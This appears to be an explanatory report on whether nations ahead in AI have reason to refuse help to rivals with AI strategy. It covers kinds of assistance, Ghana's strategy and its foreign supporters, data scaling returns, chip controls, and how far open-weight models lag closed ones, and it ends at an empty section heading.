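# Why nations may withhold AI strategy assistance from rivals

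## What is the argument for refusing to help another country with its AI strategy?

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and regulating artificial intelligence (AI). To carry it out, a government may need things that other countries have, such as officials who have written one before, trained researchers, data and computer chips. Strategy assistance is help one state gives another to plan its AI policy or acquire the means to carry it out. It can range from a few meetings between civil servants to a large shipment of advanced chips.

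One argument in national AI policy is that a country ahead in AI has little reason to help others with their AI strategy, because its data and AI capability give it an advantage, and a recipient that plans or builds well becomes a stronger competitor. This argument depends on several assumptions, which hold better for some kinds of help and some recipients than for others.

### What a national AI strategy contains

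*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* defines an AI strategy as a policy document that aims to support AI development while maximizing its benefits for society. This excludes broader digital or innovation plans, such as Brazil's E-Digital Strategy. By this definition, Canada published the first AI strategy in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had followed by December 2020. The Asset's *Global cooperation on AI governance under way* counts more than 70 countries, starting from 2016.

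Canada's federal government set aside 125 million Canadian dollars for a narrow AI plan and asked CIFAR, a research organization, to lead it. CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists four goals: more AI researchers and graduates, connected research centers in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, "thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal effects of AI, and a national research community. Much of the plan aimed to attract scarce talent, and CIFAR justified its research chairs by citing growing international competition for machine learning researchers. But the strategy also had an international advisory committee, whose members worked at Princeton, Stanford, DeepMind in London and the French national research center, among other places. Canada was therefore taking foreign advice while competing for talent, though the advisers served as individuals and not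 for their governments.

Other early strategies covered more ground. The World Economic Forum's *Why countries need to work together on AI* (2018) sorts their contents into data, talent, law and inclusion. France and Denmark were opening government data, Estonia was drafting a bill on liability for AI, and India wanted to give its citizens the skills to find good jobs. Canada also expanded its plans. According to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a second phase added support for businesses that use AI and for technical standards from 2021. The 2026 successor, the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, devotes one of its six pillars to the computing power used to train and run AI models and the other foundations of a domestic industry. It acknowledges that Canadian organizations rely on foreign providers for computing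 infrastructure and that the country depends on foreign factories for its AI chips. Canada mainly needed researchers from abroad in 2017, but by 2026 it also needed hardware, which a foreign government can block much more easily.

### Six kinds of assistance

The table lists six kinds of help, roughly from the cheapest to share to the most closely guarded.

| Kind of help | What the recipient gets | What the helper gives up |
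|---|---|---|
| Policy advice | Comments on drafts, experience from earlier strategies | Officials' time |
| Safety knowledge | Methods for testing AI systems and preventing harm | Little, unless the methods also help to build stronger systems |
| Training of people | Researchers, engineers and officials with new skills | Teaching capacity, and perhaps recruits it wanted for itself |
| Data | A copy of data sets for training AI | Exclusive use of the data |
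| Compute | Chips, or time on machines in a data center | The chips or the machine time |
| Models | Use of a trained model, or a copy of it | Control over a capability it has already paid to build |

AI developers have made a similar distinction between research to withhold and research to share. In *AI Nationalism* (June 2018), the British technology investor Ian Hogarth quoted the charter OpenAI had just published. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing of research in general, but it expected sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" to become more important.

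People are harder to place in this order. Hogarth guessed that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to leading-edge AI research and 70,000 could understand it and help commercialize it. If he was roughly right, training even a few dozen foreign specialists could matter a lot to a small country. It could also benefit the country that trains them, since some would stay.

Aaronson (2022) points out in *A Future Built on Data* that many people can use and share data without using it up. A country that shares a copy keeps the original and loses only its position as the sole holder. Compute is different because a chip in a foreign data center cannot also run at home.

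Companies, more than governments, hold the most capable models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that these companies may refuse deep access to protect proprietary information. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Once a developer has published them, neither the developer nor its government can withhold them from a particular country.

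A government may also refuse to provide data, chips or models because it fears that the recipient will misuse them, for example in surveillance or cyberattacks. Unlike the argument from advantage, this reason would apply even to a country far too weak to compete.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument from advantage has five premises:

1. Data and AI capability give a country a lasting advantage over others.
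2. Another state's gain in AI is one's own loss.
3. The help would raise the recipient's AI capability.
4. Refusing the help keeps that capability from the recipient.
5. The helper gets nothing in return that outweighs the loss.

A rough formula combines these factors. Suppose the help would add *g* to the recipient's capability, and the recipient could not get a share *s* of that gain elsewhere. Suppose also that the helper loses *h* a year for each unit of capability the recipient gains, and that the effect lasts *t* years. By refusing, the helper avoids a loss of *g* × *s* × *h* × *t*. Refusing is worthwhile if this loss is larger than *r*, the value of what the recipient would have given in return. If *g*, *s*, *h* or *t* is zero, the helper has no competitive reason to refuse.

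Take a country that holds ten million labeled hospital scans. A neighbor asks for a copy, to train a system that diagnoses disease.

- If other countries will have equally good collections within a year, the holder has no lasting advantage to protect.
- If better diagnosis next door costs the holder nothing, the neighbor's gain is not its loss.
- If the neighbor has no computers on which to train the system, the scans add nothing to its capability.
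- If another country offers similar scans, refusal changes only the supplier.
- If the neighbor sends back scans of its own that are worth more to the holder than the advantage it gives up, the holder comes out ahead.

In each case, the conclusion does not follow even if the other four premises are true. The holder might have other reasons to refuse, such as patient privacy or the cost of preparing the files, but it could not appeal to its competitive position.

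The argument's premises vary in strength with the kind of help, and the argument looks weakest for policy advice. Governments publish their strategies, so anyone who wants to copy a good one can read it, and refusing to explain it in person withholds little. The argument looks stronger for scarce inputs. Aaronson's later paper, *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024), separates policies that build up AI at home from policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI. She argues that the second kind can make it harder for firms in other countries to develop AI, and she lists data, capital, expertise and computing power as inputs that can be restricted. Expertise could include policy advice, but a country cannot get the other three by reading a published document.

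*AI Sovereignty* (2026) defends the premise of lasting advantage. It forecasts that nations and alliances with relatively more AI sovereignty, meaning more data, skilled workers, infrastructure and models of their own, will hold the strategic advantage over those with less. The forecast assumes that successive generations of AI will become an instrument of national power. The paper states the premise clearly but offers no independent evidence for it.

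*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes one way a country might get something in return for its help. A group of countries could develop safe AI together and offer access to those that join a governance regime and accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Whether a leading country would value such promises more than its lead is a question about *r*, and the answer may differ between countries.

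### Origins in 2017 and 2018

Several of these premises appear in the strategies and commentary of 2017 and 2018. China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives building "China's first-mover advantage" as one of the plan's aims and calls AI "a new focus of international competition". Under the plan, China was to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan listed the country's massive data resources among its strengths and described it as lagging in core algorithms and high-end chips.

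All this amounts to the premise of lasting advantage and much of the premise that one state's gain is another's loss. Yet the State Council's plan includes open-source sharing and active participation in AI research worldwide among its basic principles. A country that is behind in chips and algorithms has obvious reasons to favor openness, so these principles are weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

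In 2017, the Pentagon publicly raised concerns about the transfer of AI-related technology from the United States to China, according to Hogarth's timeline. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, considers a Pentagon report from that year typical of "arms race" thinking, which treats AI as a zero-sum game whose winner dominates all other nations economically, politically and militarily.

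Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would force governments to act in their own interest, and he named the result AI nationalism. He defined an arms race as a competition in which the value that each side creates is "partly a function of their relative strength over a competitor". This is close to the premise that one side's gain is the other's loss, but the word "partly" leaves room for deals from which both sides gain. He also wrote that the country that invests most effectively might end up strongest economically, or the one that invests earliest and most aggressively might end up with military supremacy, but only "in the extreme case".

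Hogarth then listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, in rough order of how common they had been. The list runs from funding research to nationalizing domestic AI companies, and includes bans on foreign takeovers, foreign investment and partnerships between domestic and foreign companies. He expected to see much more of the later items. A ban on partnerships withholds help from foreigners, but the list does not mention refusing to advise another government on its strategy. He was also predicting these measures rather than recommending them. He accepted a defensive sort of AI policy for smaller countries in the short term, and hoped that AI would eventually become a global public good.

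Later in 2018, the business scholars Esposito and Tse argued against national AI programs in *Why working together is the only way to reap the benefits of AI*. They agreed that governments' assumption that the country that finishes first will capture most of AI's value "seems accurate", but they did not think it made a national approach necessary or wise. Algorithms trained only on one country's data may pick up that country's biases, and proprietary chips may slow innovation everywhere. They expected most future value to come from the data attached to goods and services, so the largest gains would go to countries and companies with access to global data flows. Trade and immigration restrictions would therefore cost a country more than they bring in.

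This is an argument against the claim that the helper gets nothing worthwhile in return. But a country would like to receive foreign data while keeping its own, and Esposito and Tse do not explain what would stop it. China was already moving that way. Hogarth mentions a cybersecurity law under which data had to pass a review before leaving the country. Openness is worthwhile for the helper only if other countries would respond to a refusal by refusing in turn, or if the recipient has something the helper cannot get without a deal.

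Neither Hogarth nor Esposito and Tse wrote that states lack an incentive to help one another draft strategies. The 2018 World Economic Forum article makes a milder claim. Its author expected competition to drive national strategies at first and collaboration to take over eventually. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarized the article as saying that governments will first fit their policies to their own countries' needs and then align with others that have similar goals. A government can put itself first and still help others when doing so requires little sacrifice.

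Other critics objected to the language of competition itself. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warns that an AI race makes cooperation and dialogue less likely, whether the race is real or only a story. In what is now often called a race dynamic, each state speeds up or withholds help because it expects its rivals to gain if it does not. The belief that one state's gain is another's loss can then help make itself true. The dispute continued in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China and many in the American establishment accused him of "selling out" national security. Babic and Wong (2026), of the University of Hong Kong, cited the reaction as another example of zero-sum framing.

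### Rivals, allies and third countries

The argument also changes with the recipient. The claim that another state's gain is the helper's loss is most plausible when that state is a rival, meaning one whose added strength the helper expects to face in war, diplomacy or trade. Even then, how far the claim holds depends on the theory of relative gains, which concerns how much one state gains from a deal compared with another.

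An ally's added strength may benefit the helper. *Agile Alliances* (2020), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, presents its case for working with partners as a matter of America's "enduring advantage". Canada's 2026 strategy similarly promises closer partnerships with "trusted allies", while also promising less reliance on foreign suppliers. The case for helping allies is strong but not automatic, because they still compete for customers and researchers, and what one of them receives may leak to a rival.

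Third countries are neither rivals nor allies, and many can choose between suppliers. Hogarth quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who feared that most countries would have to bargain with whichever of China or the United States supplied most of their AI software, and would become economically dependent on it. The supplier would benefit from that dependence. Hogarth gives the example of a March 2018 agreement between Zimbabwe's government and CloudWalk Technology, a start-up in Guangzhou. CloudWalk was to provide its facial recognition technology in exchange for a database of Zimbabwean citizens' faces, which it would use to improve its algorithms.

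## Do countries in fact refuse to help others write AI strategies?

Advice on writing an AI strategy can be much easier to get than AI technology. Zimbabwe had to offer a database of its citizens' faces in return for CloudWalk's technology. But Germany and Britain supported Ghana's work on its AI strategy, the European Union paid for a related assessment of Ghana's readiness for AI, and international organizations publish guidance that any government can use. If a lead in AI made governments unwilling to help others plan, such support should be rare.

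The argument's third premise is that assistance would raise the recipient's AI capability. The help Ghana received may not have done so, because an adviser can improve a plan without supplying anything the country needs to carry it out.

### What AI strategies have in common

Governments that learn from one another or use the same advisers might publish similar plans. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, looked for such similarities. They searched 205 states and territories and found that 95 had published an AI strategy by the end of 2025. Another 30 were preparing one, and the governments of five more had called for one. They excluded documents that they could not obtain or that were not in English, which left 74 national strategies to compare, plus regional strategies from the European Union, the African Union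 and the Nordic and Baltic countries.

They read the strategies for goals, approaches and principles, and made a list of everything that recurred. Then they read each strategy again and marked every item on the list as present or absent, keeping the passage that supported each decision. Some items turned up almost everywhere:

| Item | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
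| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies encourage public consultation, and fewer than 35 mention human dignity or diversity and inclusion. This kind of coding is limited because it counts a passing remark about research the same as a funded research program.

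Many governments want to lead in AI, which fits the argument from advantage. But few present AI as a matter of national security in these documents. Faveri and Bhasin caution that the low figure may be misleading, because some countries cover military AI in separate defense strategies.

African countries' strategies were the closest to their regional model. Only two of their goals were missing from the African Union's continental strategy. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little AI policy capacity may have used the continental strategy as a "shared policy blueprint". They did not test this explanation and write that the causes of convergence "remain underexplored".

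Singh, Dua and Shehu's *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance* instead compared the vocabulary of documents from 53 countries, the European Union and six bodies in or linked to the United Nations, including UNESCO and the World Bank. The study used latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that finds words that tend to occur in the same documents. If "farmers", "startups" and "investments" often appear together, for example, it may group them as a topic and estimate how much of each document is about it. The results depend on settings that the user chooses, such as the number of topics. To reduce this dependence, the researchers built thousands of models and merged about 2,400 candidate topics into 18.

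Several topics followed regional lines. Spain shared one with most of the Latin American countries in the sample, and the European Union shared another with most of its members. The World Bank's documents shared a topic with the strategies of Mauritius, India, Uganda, Egypt, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. China and the United States each had a topic that no other country shared. Singh discusses this result again in Project Syndicate's *AI’s Shadow Global Governance* (2026), describing both countries' strategies as mainly concerned with global dominance, research and development, and scientific expertise.

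The two leading powers may have topics of their own only because they have distinctive laws, agencies or industries, not because they keep their thinking to themselves. Canada also had its own topic, although it had published its strategy and invited foreign advisers. Estonia had one too, and it also shared in the European topic. How countries are grouped may also depend on the analysis. The aistrategies *February AI Strategies Newsletter* summarizes a different analysis, of how countries pursue ethical AI, which placed the United States at the head of a coalition of "science and tech first movers".

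### Why similar texts do not prove assistance

Two governments can write similar strategies without any contact, so similarity alone does not show that one helped the other. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) discusses the same difficulty for public registers, in which governments list the AI systems they use. Registers may look alike because governments have similar administrative problems, because the same ideas about good governance circulate everywhere, or because there are only so many ways to describe an AI system. To show that a policy passed from one government to another, Das and Guha would want evidence of a relationship, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, or officials' own design decisions. They found no significant convergence among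 the registers over time.

Shared problems could explain much of what Faveri and Bhasin found. Almost any government that wants more AI at home will decide to support research, whoever advises it. The high figure for ethical use is also weak evidence of help, because 193 countries had already agreed to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021.

Governments also copy each other's published work. Political scientists use the term lesson-drawing for when a government deliberately studies other governments' policies to design its own. The country studied need not agree or even know. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, makes this easier by cataloging more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives from over 70 jurisdictions. States other than the most powerful can also serve as models. Singh notes that many developing countries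 are emulating India Stack, India's system for digital identity and payments.

Consultancies may also make national AI strategies resemble one another. BCG's *Framing a National AI Strategy with ASPIRE* sorts countries into types and recommends that each choose priority sectors, often five to seven. These should be sectors where data and AI have already had an impact elsewhere, that match national priorities and that are ready to adopt AI. Two governments that followed this advice could end up with similar plans without ever speaking to each other. If they had paid for the advice, it would have been an ordinary sale, and no state would have given up an advantage.

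The World Bank's closeness to developing countries is weak evidence for a similar reason. Singh and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the Bank's long role in the developing world. But Qatar and the United Arab Emirates share the topic too, and they are rich countries that do not depend on the Bank's loans. The Latin American countries do not share it, although the Bank has also been active there for decades. An interest in start-ups, farming and new markets would produce the same pattern.

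Researchers who look only at texts can also miss assistance. UNESCO worked directly with Ghana's government, yet Singh and colleagues saw little sign that UN bodies shape national plans. UNESCO's documents shared a topic with those of just one country, France, where the organization has its headquarters. One country's records can show direct help of the kind Ghana received, but they provide little evidence of how common it is.

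### How Ghana wrote its strategy

Ghana's government began with a workshop in March 2022, where a steering committee agreed on a mission and vision. More workshops for officials followed from May to October. The team also interviewed about 40 people from government, universities, companies and civil society, and consulted a database of other countries' AI policies.

Ghana's Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation's *Ghana National AI Strategy* (2023), the first version, dates from October 2023 and thanks three outside partners:

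- FAIR Forward is a program of Germany's development ministry. GIZ, the German government's development agency, runs it, and five people represented it on the project.
- Smart Africa is an alliance that promotes digital development across the continent.
- The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, served as "knowledge partner" and facilitated the work.

The ministry also consulted the Tony Blair Institute, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others. It modelled the office that would carry out the strategy on Singapore's National AI Office, Egypt's National AI Council and the United Kingdom's Office for AI.

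Ghana then took more than two years to adopt the strategy, during which it changed presidents and renamed the ministry. The final version, the Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations' *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), is dated December 2025 and adds UNESCO and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office to the list of supporters. The cabinet then approved it, according to Telecoms Chamber (2026), and President John Mahama launched it on April 24, 2026.

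UNESCO's involvement may have changed the wording of Ghana's strategy. The executive summary of the 2023 version called for AI in Ghana to be responsible, inclusive and sustainable. The 2025 version repeats this and adds that it should be "fully aligned with the UNESCO Recommendation". UNESCO joined the project between the two versions and the new wording names its document, so this is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between two countries' texts. It is still only a change of wording, and the ministry may have had its own reasons for it.

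Other additions are harder to connect with any foreign interest. The final version proposes GhanaChat, a language model trained on government data, and would require all agencies to use it and other locally made AI. One stated reason is that officials who use foreign systems send confidential information abroad. The ministry also wants to help create a private Ghanaian laboratory that would compete globally in artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most intellectual work. None of this was among the 31 recommendations of 2023. Germany and Britain therefore supported a strategy under which Ghana would buy less foreign AI and try to compete with foreign developers. The documents do not identify who wrote each recommendation, so the two governments may never have encouraged these ideas. GIZ still stayed on as a partner in carrying out the strategy, according to *Ghana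 launches National AI Strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth* (2026), from Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations.

### Who pays for the advice

Foreign governments or the European Union funded much of the help Ghana received. The table also includes a project that started in Accra in June 2026 but is meant for the whole African Union. *Securing Ghana's Digital Future* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), describes this project.

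| Helper | Kind of help | Source of support |
|---|---|---|
| FAIR Forward | Technical and financial assistance with the strategy | Germany |
| British High Commission | Technical and financial assistance with the strategy | United Kingdom |
| UNESCO | Assessment of Ghana's readiness for AI | European Union |
| UNDP and a peacekeeping training center in Accra | Training and support in AI and cybersecurity governance for African Union members | Japan |

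UNESCO calls its method the Readiness Assessment Methodology. A national steering committee oversees the assessment, which brings in groups from outside government and is supposed to give officials evidence to guide their policies. In Ghana, the ministry and UNESCO presented the report for discussion on March 31, 2026, after the strategy was complete, so the report could help with carrying out the strategy but hardly with writing it.

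Other organizations mainly provide documents. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* examines agriculture, local language models and regulation, and its findings are to feed into a toolkit for governments. The African Union offers its members the continental strategy. In 2021, Smart Africa published a blueprint for African AI strategies, which it wrote with GIZ and GFA Consulting. Ghana's ministry notes that its strategy's eight pillars overlap with the blueprint's. German aid thus contributed to Ghana's strategy in two ways, through the blueprint and FAIR Forward's staff. If other African governments also used the blueprint, that could explain some of the similarity that Faveri and Bhasin attribute to the African Union.

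African governments accept common guidance even though some of them have competing goals. Ghana aims to become Africa's leading AI hub by 2035, and Kenya states the same ambition in its 2025 strategy. Only one can succeed, and they will compete for some of the same investors and engineers. But neither has an obvious way to stop the other from reading the African Union's strategy, and both may gain if the region becomes more attractive to investors.

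All these helpers could have motives of their own. An adviser may hope that the recipient will adopt its rules, buy from its companies or support it in international negotiations. For example, China and the United States compete to offer other countries technology and training. In the previous section's formula, these benefits are part of *r*, the value of what the helper gets in return. They need not be large, because giving advice takes few resources.

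### Does advice make a country stronger in AI?

A rival would care about advice only if the advice added noticeably to the recipient's capability, the quantity *g* in the formula. Ghana's own analysis suggests that it had bigger problems than a lack of good plans. The ministry lists unreliable and expensive electricity, too few data centers, a shortage of AI professors, little venture capital and poor local data. 4G coverage averages 41 percent in rural areas, against 88 percent in towns. Advisers cannot remove these weaknesses by pointing them out.

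Ghana's targets for computing power show how far a country can be from having the means to carry out its strategy. The strategy sets a national target of 10²¹ operations per second by 2027 and 10²⁵ by 2035. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. Ghana would therefore need the equivalent of a million H100s by 2027 and ten billion by 2035, which is more than one for every person on Earth. The news site ModernGhana reports that the government will invest $250 million in a computing center. If it spent all of this on H100s at $25,000 each, it would get 10,000, or one percent of what it needs for 2027. Newer chips are faster, but not nearly fast enough to close the gap.

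Either nobody checked these figures against the budget or the ministry kept them as an aspiration. In both cases, several years of foreign advice did not produce a realistic plan for the input that matters most for building large models. A smaller sign of haste is that the vision statement is headed "Ghana 2035" but still promises a transformed society by 2033, the date in the earlier version.

The strategy has similar gaps in education, its first pillar. Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026), in *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI*, found that the strategy gives more attention to national readiness than to what schools should do. It offers much on AI literacy, vocational training and skills for young people, but less on how to train new teachers, what pupils should learn at each stage and how to handle AI in exams. They also cite researchers who warn against importing policy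 models without checking whether they suit local schools. A general plan written elsewhere would be of limited use to a Ghanaian teacher.

Good advice could still have a real effect. A strategy may persuade a finance ministry to pay for a data center, or keep it from buying equipment that nobody can run. Ghana's plan includes a fund of five billion cedis for its first five years and an authority to coordinate the work. If foreign advisers helped bring these about, the eventual gain in the country's capability may be worth more than the advisers' time. Nobody has measured such an effect for Ghana, and it would be difficult to measure because the government might have taken the same steps without the advisers.

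The countries most likely to benefit from help are also the least likely to threaten the helper. A government with no AI specialists can learn a lot from a few experienced officials, but it usually lacks the chips, engineers and companies to compete with the country that sent them. Governments that could compete mostly have their own experts. The exceptions would be countries with plenty of money and hardware but little administrative experience, where advice might help them compete. Even they would gain more from detailed knowledge of how to run a large computing cluster or train a model, but that is technical assistance, which is much more sensitive to share.

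### Has any government refused?

Neither Faveri and Bhasin nor Singh and colleagues report a government refusing a request for advice on an AI strategy. However, they studied published strategies, which are unlikely to mention failed requests. Ghana's acknowledgments have the same limitation, since a ministry thanks only those who helped. A government can also refuse without going on record, by not replying or by saying that its staff are busy. The absence of known refusals is therefore weak evidence that they do not happen. The recorded cases of help are stronger evidence, because they show directly that some governments ahead of Ghana in AI chose to help it.

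These cases are evidence against the broad claim that a country ahead in AI has little reason to help anyone. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that it has little reason to help rivals. Ghana is not a rival of Germany, Britain or Japan, and it is too far behind to become one soon. Members of the European Union are somewhat closer to being rivals, because their companies compete for the same customers and researchers. The Union still asked every member in 2019 to draft an AI policy, and had already published a strategy they could follow. But its members also share a market and a body of law, which give them reasons to cooperate that the United States and China lack.

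Refusing to advise a rival would make little difference, since rivals can read each other's published strategies. A government that wants to slow a rival has better ways to do it. Singh writes that American policymakers hope to use their country's advanced chips and data centers as leverage over the rest of the world.

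## Does a lead in data or AI give a country a lasting advantage?

Chips and data centers give a country leverage only while other countries have nothing as good. Other advantages in AI can run out too, so the argument for withholding help depends on their lasting long enough to matter. In the argument's formula, *t* is the number of years the help would affect the helper. If the recipient would have caught up within three months anyway, *t* is about 0.25, and refusing avoids one-twentieth of the loss it would avoid if catching up would have taken five years.

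### Is China the Saudi Arabia of data?

Sharing data does not use it up, but its holder can keep the only copy. People disagree about how much exclusive access is worth.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee thought a lead in data was very valuable. If data is the new oil, he wrote, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". China has 1.4 billion people, an extensive surveillance network and a government with access to private companies' data.

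CSET's *Messier than Oil* disputes the comparison of data to oil. One barrel of crude oil can usually replace another, but records of what people buy online are of little use for teaching a drone to recognize a tank. CSET considers comparisons of countries' total raw data too simple and would compare countries one application at a time. In each application, the country that first finishes storing, cleaning and labeling the relevant data is ahead, because it can start training and testing algorithms sooner. This is only a head start, because a rival that can collect similar data can do the same work later.

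Military AI needs data from the environments in which it will operate, and little transfers to it from commercial data or models. CSET therefore thinks China's commercial data is unlikely to give the country an advantage in military operations. Goldman and Grossman (2026), a strategist at the US National Security Agency and a data scientist at the University of Chicago, give data a larger role. They want armed forces to compete for "analytic superiority", which comes from collecting and processing data, building models on it and putting those models into military systems. The two positions are compatible if the data comes from a military's own sensors and operations, but in that case the advantage depends little on the size of a country's population or online retail sector.

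CloudWalk's agreement with Zimbabwe also fits the view that data is specific to its use. China has a vast number of surveillance cameras, but the Chinese company still wanted data on Zimbabwean faces, which it could not easily get at home. Zimbabwe could supply this data even though it is not a data superpower.

### How much better is more data?

Even when two countries have the same kind of data, the larger collection may not be much more useful. Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind estimated the effect for language models in 2022. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

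L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts during training, and D is the amount of text. E is the error that remains however large the model and its data, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited data. A and B are constants.

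Only the third term, the error from limited data, depends on the amount of data. Doubling the data multiplies this term by 2^-0.28, or about 0.82, which cuts it by about 18 percent. The next doubling cuts what is left by the same percentage, which is a smaller amount.

| Amount of data | Data-limited error, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Original amount | 100% |
| 2 times as much | 82% |
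| 4 times as much | 68% |
| 10 times as much | 52% |
| 100 times as much | 28% |

China has about four times as many people as the United States. If data grew in proportion to population, the part of model error caused by limited data would be about a third lower in China. That would be a real advantage, but the United States could make up for some of it by training larger models, since model size also affects total error. Similarly, a country short of chips could partly compensate with more data.

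The exponent of 0.28 comes from text, and other kinds of data may behave differently. Even a small reduction in error can be valuable if the remaining errors are missed tumors. The formula also describes only the effect of adding more data of the same kind, so it does not apply to a country that has no data on a disease, where the first few thousand scans could matter a great deal.

Diminishing returns also mean that the country with less data usually gains more from sharing. Suppose the country with ten million hospital scans pools them with a neighbor that has one million. If the same exponent applied, the neighbor's data-limited error would fall by about half, while the larger holder's would fall by less than 3 percent. Both countries would then have the same eleven million scans, so the larger holder would lose its lead in accuracy in exchange for a very small improvement, though that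 lead was smaller than the difference in scan counts suggests. The larger holder would gain more if the neighbor's scans covered patients or diseases that were rare in its own collection.

### Police video and Chinese facial recognition firms

Government data can give the firms that receive it a measurable advantage. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied facial recognition companies in China. These companies need video of the same faces from many angles, and the police have far more of it than any private firm. A company typically gets access by winning a contract to process it for the police.

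The economists compared only companies that had won police contracts, because such companies may already be better than others, and a contract also brings money, prestige and connections. They called a contract data-rich if the local prefecture had more high-resolution surveillance cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Then they counted each company's software products before and after its first police contract. If data made the difference, output should have risen more after data-rich contracts.

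One year after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released about one more commercial product than they would have with data-scarce ones. After three years the difference was 1.9 products, or 20.2 percent of what companies had produced before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9 percent. The two groups had not differed in output or its trend before the contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the change. Beraja and colleagues also ruled out capital, reputation, access to markets and political connections as explanations.

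The commercial products are more surprising, because work for the police could have taken engineers away from them. But a company can use the same data, or an algorithm trained on it, to build systems for both a police force and a chain of shops. The companies also released more software for storing and transmitting data, so they probably got better at handling large data sets. A foreign government would not gain that skill from a copy of the video.

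The study supports the claim that a state can create an advantage by deciding who gets its data. The advantage was still growing after three years, which is a long time in AI. However, the study counts registered products and does not measure their accuracy or sales. It also compares Chinese companies with one another, so it cannot show how much of China's position in facial recognition came from police data. Government data is also more likely to help in facial recognition than in many other fields, because private companies have no good substitute for street video. In the study's model, the effect can disappear where private data can replace the government's.

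### Which leads can a government protect?

Chips are easier to withhold than data because nobody can copy them. A government can restrict their sale, as the United States has done with China, and the buyer then has to smuggle them, rent time on machines abroad or make its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, compares chips to uranium in the nuclear age. The three expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A country with twice as many chips could run roughly twice as many AI workers of the same quality.

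A lead in chips needs constant renewal, since each new generation makes the old stock less valuable. It also depends on factories that take years to build, which makes it hard for a laggard to catch up but also leaves the leader vulnerable. Taiwan is central to the production of AI chips, so a conflict there could end the leader's advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more chips at home in case that happens.

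Governments have less control over people. They can refuse to train foreign researchers or give them visas, but those researchers may work for a rival instead. Canada's first AI strategy aimed to attract talent, and Hendrycks and colleagues likewise list easier immigration for AI scientists among their measures for economic security. Admitting foreign researchers is therefore often the way to gain an advantage in talent, although they may later go home with knowledge that no government can take back.

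A company can withhold a trained model by running it only on its own computers and choosing its customers, but it cannot prevent others from building one that is just as good. The length of its lead therefore depends on how quickly they do so.

### How quickly do others catch up with the best models?

Almost any country can obtain the best open-weight model without asking permission. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not publish the parameters. He used an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

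On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed American model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier gaps at release were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so these examples do not show the gap steadily shrinking or growing.

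Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government with access to those models could have a longer lead than his figures suggest.

Other estimates of the gap depend on the kind of test:

- Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its index of general capability.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimated about 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. At the rate closed models were improving, this means they could handle tasks 1.74 times as long.
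- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in the skills needed for hacking and defending computers.
- *How far behind are open models?* compares tests whose questions are public with tests whose questions are private. The lag was four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones.

Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models for well-known tests, so the private tests may better predict how a model would perform on new problems. Their results also suggest that the headline figure of about three months is too short for some purposes.

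### How far ahead of China is the United States?

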